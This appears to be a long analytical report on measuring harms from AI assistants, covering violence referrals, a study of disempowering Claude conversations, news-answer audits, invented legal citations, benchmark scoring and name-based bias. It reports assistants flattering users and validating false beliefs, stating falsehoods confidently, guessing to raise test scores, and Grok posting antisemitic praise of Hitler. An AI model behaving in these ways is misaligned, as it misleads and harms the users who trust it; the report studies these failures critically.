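OpenAI reports far more cases when the evidence is clearer. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Images of child abuse are illegal in themselves, and software can recognise known ones by comparing digital fingerprints. A violent conversation, however, may be fiction, anger or research, so a reviewer has to predict what the user will do.

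### What a looser test would cost

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Imagine that in one year automated systems flag 100,000 accounts for possible violence, and that 100 of them belong to people who are really planning an attack. Reviewers can apply a strict test or a looser one. (All these figures are invented, including the error rates.)

| | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
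| Share of planners whom reviewers refer | 30% | 80% |
| Share of harmless users whom reviewers refer | 0.1% | 2% |
| Planners referred | 30 | 80 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 1,998 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 23% | 4% |

The looser test leads to correct referrals for 50 more planners and false referrals for about 1,900 more harmless people, or 38 false referrals for each additional planner. If only 10 of the 100,000 accounts belonged to planners, the ratio would be about 380 to one. Some planners would never have acted. If one in ten would have carried out an attack, and the police could stop half of those attacks after a referral, the 50 extra correct referrals would prevent 2.5 attacks, with about 760 false referrals for each attack prevented.

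Whether this is acceptable depends largely on how the police respond. A phone call is a minor intrusion if it helps prevent a mass shooting, but sending armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis could cause the kind of harm the referral was meant to prevent. MobileSyrup reports that OpenAI has defended a strict test for referrals by arguing that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy.

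The police may also be able to screen out many false referrals with little effort, because they have information that OpenAI lacks. Under the looser test, the odds that a referred user is a planner are 80 to 1,998, or about 1 to 25. Suppose the police have previously removed guns from the user's home, and that this is 50 times as common among planners as among harmless users who are referred. The odds then rise to about 2 to 1. A referral that is weak evidence by itself could therefore justify a visit, and the police could close most of the others after checking their records. This would spare many people a visit, but the police would still receive private conversations from nearly 2,000 harmless users.

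Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reporting to the police. OpenAI mentioned transparency about its reporting in its February letter, part of which the AI Incident Database reproduces, and plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but, as Rijo notes, has not listed the measures it will include.

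Outsiders could use counts of referrals, with the outcome of each, to estimate how many are false, but not how many people planning violence the reviewers missed. To find that out, OpenAI would have to check which of the users it flagged but did not report later committed or attempted violence.

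## Over-trust in Claude: a study of 1.5 million conversations

OpenAI's 0.15% figure is the share of weekly users who show emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?*, released in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues studied how an assistant might change what people believe, value and do. They used automated graders to analyze 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

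### Three distortions and four amplifying factors

Over-trust is fairly easy to recognise when a user accepts an assistant's wrong answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that most research on reliance uses tasks with a verifiable answer. Over-trust is harder to recognise in personal questions, because nobody can look up whether a user ought to leave a partner. Sharma and colleagues therefore include the user's own values in their standard. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their values, or their actions conflict with those values.

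Chat logs rarely reveal someone's deeper values, so the study mostly measures the potential for three kinds of distortion. Anthropic illustrates them in its summary with a user who asks whether a partner is being manipulative:

- Reality distortion: Claude confirms the suspicion without question, and the user's beliefs about the relationship become less accurate.
- Value-judgment distortion: Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, which may displace values the user really holds.
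- Action distortion: Claude drafts a confrontational message, which the user sends as written and may later regret.

The grader rates each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude lets a mistaken statistic pass | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
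| Value-judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user repeatedly asks what to do about significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across several areas of life |

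Ratings on the reality scale depend mainly on Claude's answers, but ratings on the other two depend heavily on what the user asks for. A conversation in which the user keeps asking for moral verdicts on trivial matters can be rated mild even if Claude responds appropriately, so the rates don't count only Claude's failures.

The study also rates four "amplifying factors", which may make distortion more likely but are not harms in themselves. Authority projection means placing Claude above oneself, from saying "you know better than me" to calling it "Master". Attachment ranges from looking forward to chats to treating Claude as a spouse. Reliance and dependency means struggling to function without Claude. Vulnerability covers crises, isolation and major upheavals in the user's life.

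Distortion potential was more common in conversations rated higher on these factors. Part of this link may come from the definitions, because the same grader assigned both ratings from the same text. For example, a user who writes "I trust your judgment more than mine" gives evidence of both authority projection and severe value-judgment distortion.

Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. The researchers compare losing other skills to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. One reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, asked why it treats coding help as benign. Under this definition, a programmer who forgets how to code hasn't lost control over their life. The grader's instructions apply the same principle to homework.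 A student who submits Claude's essay for a science class gets a rating of none, while one who does so for an ethics class gets at least a mild rating. By contrast, the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described handing over their learning as a form of dependence. A study that used their definition would find more over-trust in the same conversations.

### From conversations to rates

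The researchers took 1,499,397 random conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 62% of that week's traffic went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for later models. The analysis had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened every conversation. It discarded purely technical or factual ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
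2. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated these on all seven scales.
3. Where it found moderate or severe distortion potential, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
4. Opus described the behaviour in each relevant conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone.

The last step protects privacy, but it means the researchers read summaries instead of the conversations behind their rates. During development, they found that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

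| | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value-judgment distortion potential | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

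Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users, but that number measures people's circumstances, not the assistant's mistakes.

Action distortion potential is the most common of the three distortions at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level, so the ranking depends on where the grader draws the line between moderate and severe.

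### What the overall average hides

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, though the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounts for about 40% of conversations.

We can estimate the overall rate from the number of conversations with moderate or severe potential for each distortion: 7,200 for reality, 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for actions. The total is between 13,172 conversations (0.9% of the sample), if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 28,255 (1.9%), if they never overlap. The rate for relationships is roughly four to nine times the overall rate. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* asked how strongly the categories correlate, and without knowing that, we can't get the overall rate by adding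 the published rates.

A serious change in one topic would barely shift an average this low. If conversations about relationships made up 5% of traffic and their rate doubled from 8% to 16%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points.

The topic with the most potential for distortion didn't have the most signs of actual distortion. Anthropic's chart shows those signs in about 0.65% of conversations on society and culture and 0.57% of those on relationships.

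### Can the grader identify severe cases?

The screening model is probably a minor source of error. In a test on 5,000 user-rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found anything moderate or severe. It missed fewer of the more serious cases. If it also discarded 12% of the conversations with severe reality distortion potential, the true rate would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%. However, the test treats Opus's ratings as correct, and its sample was unusual. The screener discarded 78% of the user-rated conversations, compared with 93% of ordinary traffic.

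The evidence for Opus's own ratings is much weaker. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level as the human in 74% of them and was within one level in 96%. Sharma and colleagues emphasise the second figure, given as "over 95%", when they describe agreement as high.

Agreement within one level is a poor test of a count of severe cases, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. A grader that answered "mild" every time would agree whenever the human chose none, mild or moderate. For action distortion potential, there were roughly 13,000 moderate cases and 250 severe ones. If Opus wrongly rated 2% of 13,000 moderate conversations as severe, it would create 260 false severe cases, more than the published count, and all of them would still count as agreement.

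Opus could also have rated harmless conversations as severe. Another reader of the LessWrong post suspected that when a rate is below one in a thousand, false positives alone might exceed it. The screener makes this less likely because it filtered out 93% of the traffic before Opus saw it. Opus read 110,233 conversations and found severe reality distortion potential in roughly 1,140, so it would have to misjudge about one in 97, or 1%, to produce the whole count by mistake. But a test on 50 conversations can't rule that out. If all 50 had been harmless and Opus had rated none of them severe, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate would still be about 6%.

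The published rate is probably too high for at least one scale, authority projection. Opus had instructions to ignore conversations in which users place themselves above Claude, for example by making it call them "Master", but these were the second most common type among 539 conversations it flagged as moderate or severe.

The researchers warn against reading their results as highly precise estimates. The study's evidence that these patterns exist and concentrate in personal topics is stronger than its evidence for any particular rate of severe cases.

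### Signs of actual distortion

Opus found signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). It found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%) and no cases of actual value-judgment distortion.

Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

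The narrow intervals cover only sampling error. A rate of 0.048% corresponds to about 720 conversations, and a count of that size would typically vary by chance between about 670 and 770, which accounts for the whole interval. The interval therefore doesn't include mistakes by the grader. It also treats conversations as independent, although one user may contribute several. When Anthropic later reduced another sample of 1 million conversations to unique users, about 639,000 remained.

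The three results also aren't comparable with each other, because Opus applied a different test for each. For beliefs, a user only had to express a firm new belief in something false. For actions, the user had to act on Claude's influence and then express regret or recognise that the action went against their own judgment. For values, the user had to adopt a moral view from Claude and later disown it. Few people would do both within one conversation, so we can infer little from the count of zero. We also can't conclude that Claude distorts beliefs more often than actions.

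Sharma and colleagues think the figures are probably a lower bound, because they saw only single conversations and users may never report back. Most users with signs of distorted beliefs still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

False alarms, however, would inflate the count. The researchers tested the graders that detect actual distortion on only a handful of real examples. The 720 cases are about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so a 10% false-positive rate within that group could account for all 720. Opus also had to decide whether each belief was false, often from one person's account of a dispute. If a user becomes convinced that a spouse is abusive, the transcript may not show whether the user is right. The figures are a lower bound only if Opus missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. That is plausible because users report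 back so little, but the study can't confirm it.

### Why users liked these conversations

Claude.ai users can rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 564,000 rated conversations, 80% of which had a thumbs up. For all three distortions, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern held across topics, so extra complaints about faulty code do not explain it.

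Users had usually asked for the responses they received. The most common source of reality distortion potential was sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). A person who wants to hear that a colleague is plotting against them may be pleased when Claude agrees, and cannot tell from the conversation that the answer is wrong. Even conversations with signs of actual belief distortion had above-average ratings.

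User ratings were below average where the grader found actual distortion of actions or values. The grader identified those cases partly by users' regret, so the low ratings are less informative than they appear. An operator who watched only ratings would notice people who already regretted what they had done but miss those who still believed something false.

This matters for training because developers often use human ratings to build a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to favour them. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring response from progressively larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering answers, they should have been selected more often as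 the sets grew, but the rate hardly changed in either direction. On these prompts, the preference model neither amplified nor corrected for users' taste for validation. The researchers caution that their grader was noisy in this test too.

### The unexplained rise in 2025

In the same feedback data, moderate or severe distortion potential became more common between October 2024 and November 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The researchers applied the same grader to every month, so a change in grading standards can't explain the increase. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too.

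The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared soon after release. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving feedback.

Better models may also have attracted fewer complaints about ordinary failures, which would make worrying conversations a larger share of the remaining rated conversations. We can estimate this effect from the share of thumbs down, which fell from 24.3% to 16.4%. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 243 complaints and 40 worrying conversations. If enough complaints about ordinary failures disappear to bring the share of thumbs down to 16.4%, about 905 conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 4.0% to 4.4%. This effect alone is probably too small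 to explain a sharp rise.

The feedback data also aren't representative of ordinary traffic. Signs of actual belief distortion reached about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in the December sample of general traffic.

### Later studies of reliance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%. This complicates the earlier study, whose instructions treat pushback as a sign that users are thinking for themselves, since some users may push back because they want Claude to agree with them.

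Anthropic then trained new models on artificial relationship conversations based on these patterns. To test for sycophancy, it had models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. When the topic was relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to the new training data alone.

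Others have proposed teaching users instead. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares an AI-literacy course with Sharma and colleagues' categories and finds that the course addresses the three distortions better than it addresses attachment or reliance. Teaching people how Claude works might help them see it less as an authority or partner, but the paper identifies no direct evidence for this.

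*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates among people who use AI as a companion. The study analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. Signs of emotional over-reliance appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts (about 72) and observable harm in 10.5% (about 12). Even if all 12 were among the 72, five out of six transcripts with signs of over-reliance showed no observable harm. These rates aren't comparable with Claude's, because the participants used companion apps, volunteered their chats and often supplied several sessions in one transcript.

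Nguyen and colleagues could in principle follow changes over time, but most histories were too short. The median history covered 0.1 days (about two and a half hours) among the 63 people in the wider donated dataset with usable timestamps. A few very long histories raised the mean to 92 days.

In a trial, researchers can follow people for longer and ask them about things that chat logs don't show. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that getting emotional support from AI makes people more likely to seek it there again. Its most direct evidence is a 28-day study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. At the start and end, they said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

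Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In one trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice. They also cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which found that talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. This is direct evidence that excessive agreement can change what people are prepared to do, but the experiment didn't measure how often this happens among Claude's users.

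## Confident misinformation: errors in news answers and false citations in court

Confident misinformation is easier to grade than over-trust because the grader can often look up the right answer. Some researchers put questions to assistants and have people grade the answers, which gives a rate. One large audit of this kind found serious problems in 45% of answers about the news. Other researchers list cases in which somebody used a false answer and got into trouble, which gives a count with no denominator. One well-known list contains 2,334 court cases from around the world.

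### An audit of answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the audit with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The questions came from audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

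Journalists marked 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising, which means adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain. For each, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

| Answers with significant issues | All | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
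| Of any kind | 45% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |

The share with any problem, including minor ones, was 81%.

The 45% figure can include true answers that failed on sourcing, for example because they cited nothing. Gemini also raises the average, and the other three assistants together come to about 34%. The 20% figure for accuracy is the closest to a rate of confident misinformation, and it hardly differs among the four assistants. Some errors were basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the new law banned selling and supplying them. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems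 with those quotes, and some quotes appeared to be invented.

The journalists did not score confidence separately, but the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later as they began to search the web. Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months on a space station instead of the planned eight days when Gemini denied that astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film.

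The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. An audit with more questions like the first would have found a lower rate for the same assistants. The result is also less precise than 2,709 answers would suggest, because they cover only 30 questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of just 0.05, the full set gives about as much information as 500 independent answers, and the margin of error on the 45% grows from about two percentage points to more than four.

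The journalists also worked for broadcasters that want more control over how assistants use their content, which may have made them stricter. This possible bias matters more for judgements about context than for accuracy, because outsiders can check the facts.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in mid-2025, too large a drop to be due to chance alone. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The comparison is rough, and the first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants.

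In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the study on a rolling basis. The BBC's 2025 tests used GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

### Court cases with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the list *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often material invented by AI reached the courts. The list includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on such material. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, but Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Other lists use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases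 & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases.

The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the fakes instead of promptly correcting them. Charlotin lists ten fabricated citations, seven misrepresented ones and a false quote in this entry, but counts them as one case.

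AI did not cause a loss in every case on the list. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian man who represented himself cited authorities that did not exist, and the court dismissed his appeal. The court also found no merit in the rest of his appeal, so he would probably have lost anyway.

The list has grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the first two totals below. The October total comes from the blog of Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, and the latest comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

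| Date | Cases on the list |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Some of this growth could come from people looking harder for cases. eDiscovery Today doubts it, because a better search should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a case is listed only if a judge noticed the problem at the time and wrote about it. If judges in 2023 seldom checked for invented citations, no later search of their decisions will find the ones they missed.

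The number of new cases seems to have fallen recently. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because cases reach the list late. Charlotin added 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and 23 November 2026, but the four quarterly counts add up to only 1,390. The other 254 or so must date from 2025 or earlier. Some will be from the last two weeks of December, but many took longer to surface, so the latest quarters will probably gain cases too. The kind of error may also be changing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes legal mistakes that range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt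 the client. A judge can discover a fake case by looking it up, but a weak argument looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The list also leaves out fake citations that nobody spotted, those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them, and bad legal advice that never led to a court filing. About 68% of the cases in October were from the United States, where Charlotin has better access to court records, so the list can't show which countries have the worst problem. It can't be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin concludes that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

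Invented citations are far more numerous in science, where researchers can check every reference in a paper automatically. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI invented 146,932 of those published in 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with a count of court cases, since one case can contain many false citations, but it comes from searching the papers themselves rather than waiting for somebody to get into trouble.

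### From a wrong answer to a recorded harm

Several things have to happen before a wrong answer appears on a list like Charlotin's. The user has to believe it, fail to check it and act on it. The action has to cause serious harm, and somebody has to record that harm and connect it to the assistant. Each step removes most or many of the cases, as this example with invented percentages illustrates.

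| Step | Share that reaches this step | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a wrong answer | | 1,000,000 |
| The user believes it | 50% | 500,000 |
| Nobody checks it | 40% | 200,000 |
| The user acts on it | 5% | 10,000 |
| The action causes serious harm | 2% | 200 |
| Somebody records the harm | 5% | 10 |

A million wrong answers lead to 200 serious harms, ten of which are recorded. If everyone stopped checking the answers, there would be 500 serious harms and 25 records, with no change in the assistant's accuracy. If record-keepers instead caught ten times as many of the original harms, there would be 100 records but still 200 harms.

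In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. People may be more or less careful in practice than these answers suggest.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that checking an assistant's output can use up the hours the assistant saves. It cites a study of service workers who neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Even people who know the subject well can miss errors. Axios reports that a book about AI's effect on reality contained several made-up or misattributed quotes, and that a reporter who covered AI lost his job over invented quotes in a story.

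Whether a user acts on an AI's error depends on the subject. Someone who wrongly believes that Francis is still pope will rarely do anything harmful because of it. A lawyer who puts a false citation in a brief has already acted on it, and the opposing lawyer and the judge have reasons to look it up. Courts therefore probably record a much larger share of AI errors than most other institutions. Scientific publishing has weaker checks, and Yin finds that journals and the moderators of preprints (papers posted before peer review) catch only a fraction of invented references.

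The steps also affect one another, since users may check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. That would keep serious harms rarer than the table implies, but only among users who are able to check. Even specialised legal research tools that look up real documents hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33%. A law firm can have a second person read the cited cases, but Hicks notes that most of the people in Charlotin's cases were representing themselves, and that people often do so because they can't get a lawyer.

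### Why accuracy scores hide wrong answers

An assistant would avoid many of these errors if it admitted when it didn't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests discourage such admissions.

Part of the problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling patterns from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, and a particular person's birthday may appear in the training data only once or never. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that the share of such facts a freshly pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays, even if the training data contain no errors.

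Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of scoring.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points if it answers. This is above zero only if

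p > L / (1 + L)

A tester who wants answers only when the model is more than 50% sure should therefore set the penalty at 1. For 75% the penalty is 3, and for 90% it is 9.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Their scores, calculated below from the published percentages, depend heavily on the choice of penalty.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
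|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No specific answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer reverses the ranking. GPT-5-thinking-mini is still unreliable on these questions, since it was wrong in 26 of the 48 cases it answered. With a penalty of 1 point or more, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

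The prompts for these models mentioned no penalty for wrong answers, so the models had no incentive to abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stated the scoring rule in the question itself. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

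The researchers also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. On the ordinary test this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment shows which scoring rules would reward caution, but it doesn't measure how much the existing tests have influenced any developer.

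SimpleQA's error rates don't apply to everyday use, where people ask different questions and assistants can often search the web. Searching doesn't remove the incentive, though, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing. A single penalty for wrong answers also treats all mistakes alike, while Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

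### Errors per claim and errors per answer

An operator can avoid the problem of unrepresentative questions by grading answers to prompts from its production traffic. But these answers may contain dozens of facts, while a SimpleQA answer contains one, so the operator has to decide whether to count individual false claims or answers with at least one false claim. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating an open-ended answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to consider how many it contains.

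Suppose an operator grades 1,000 answers with 20 factual claims each and finds that 200 of the 20,000 claims are false, a rate of 1% per claim. If the errors fall at random, about 182 answers (18%) will contain at least one, since 1 − 0.99^20 is about 0.182. If each affected answer contains ten errors, only 20 answers (2%) will be affected.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If errors are random and the rate is the same 1% per claim, about 5% of answers with five claims contain an error, compared with 33% of answers with 40 claims. A new model that writes longer answers could therefore mislead more users even if its rate per claim stays the same. That rate could even fall if the model added obvious facts to its answers while making just as many mistakes.

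By the same arithmetic, if each news answer contained ten claims and errors occurred at random, an error rate of 20% per answer, like the EBU's figure for accuracy, would mean that about 2.2% of claims were wrong.

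## Discriminatory outputs: the ChatGPT name study and Grok's antisemitic posts

A discriminatory answer may contain nothing false or rude, so checking it against the facts may not reveal the discrimination. If a user named Mary asks for career ideas, ChatGPT can reasonably suggest nursing. That suggestion is evidence of discrimination only if ChatGPT suggests becoming a doctor when a user named John sends the same words. Neither user sees the other's answer, and a grader that reads one conversation at a time will pass both.

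Researchers count such cases by sending matched pairs of requests, identical except for one detail about the user, and comparing the answers. Social scientists used this method long before chatbots existed. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers made-up job applications, and those with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

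Anyone can recognise open hatred in a single answer, without comparing it with others. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly praised Hitler. The posts all came within a few hours, which made the harm difficult to measure.

### Swapping the user's name

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used matched pairs to test OpenAI's own models. First-person fairness means fairness to the person chatting. Most earlier research dealt with fairness to third parties, such as job applicants ranked by an AI system. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example because its memory feature had stored it.

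The researchers collected 1.1 million real prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Six models answered these prompts as if the user had a name typical of a particular gender or race, and GPT-4o graded the pairs of answers.

The researchers first gave the grader labels showing which group had received each answer, and it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels, it often classified the swapped pair as a stereotype too, which is a contradiction. They therefore hid the labels and had the grader identify which answer a stereotype would assign to a woman. They also presented each pair in both orders, in case the grader was biased towards the first answer.

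Chance can also produce what looks like a stereotype. One user asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model ignores names and picks each meaning half the time. In 25% of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% it will be the other way round. The researchers subtract the second rate from the first. If a is the probability that a woman's answer is about education, and b is the same probability for a man, the net rate is

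a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

The net rate is zero if the name makes no difference. If women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the two rates are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%. But a result from a single prompt is weak evidence, because the difference between the names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request for projects.

### How often answers followed a stereotype

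The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on random English prompts, but it was higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, had a rate above 2% when writing stories. The other five stayed below 1% on every task.

Measuring a rate this low takes many pairs. If the grader gave yes-or-no ratings and the true net rate were 0.1%, a test with 1,000 pairs would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, twice the rate. With 20,000 pairs, the margin would be about 0.05 points.

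The rate also depended on how the model received the name. For GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from the memory feature as when it came from custom instructions, a profile users write about themselves. One possible reason is that ChatGPT gives the model this profile with a note that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. An auditor who tested only custom instructions would have underestimated the rate for people who use memory.

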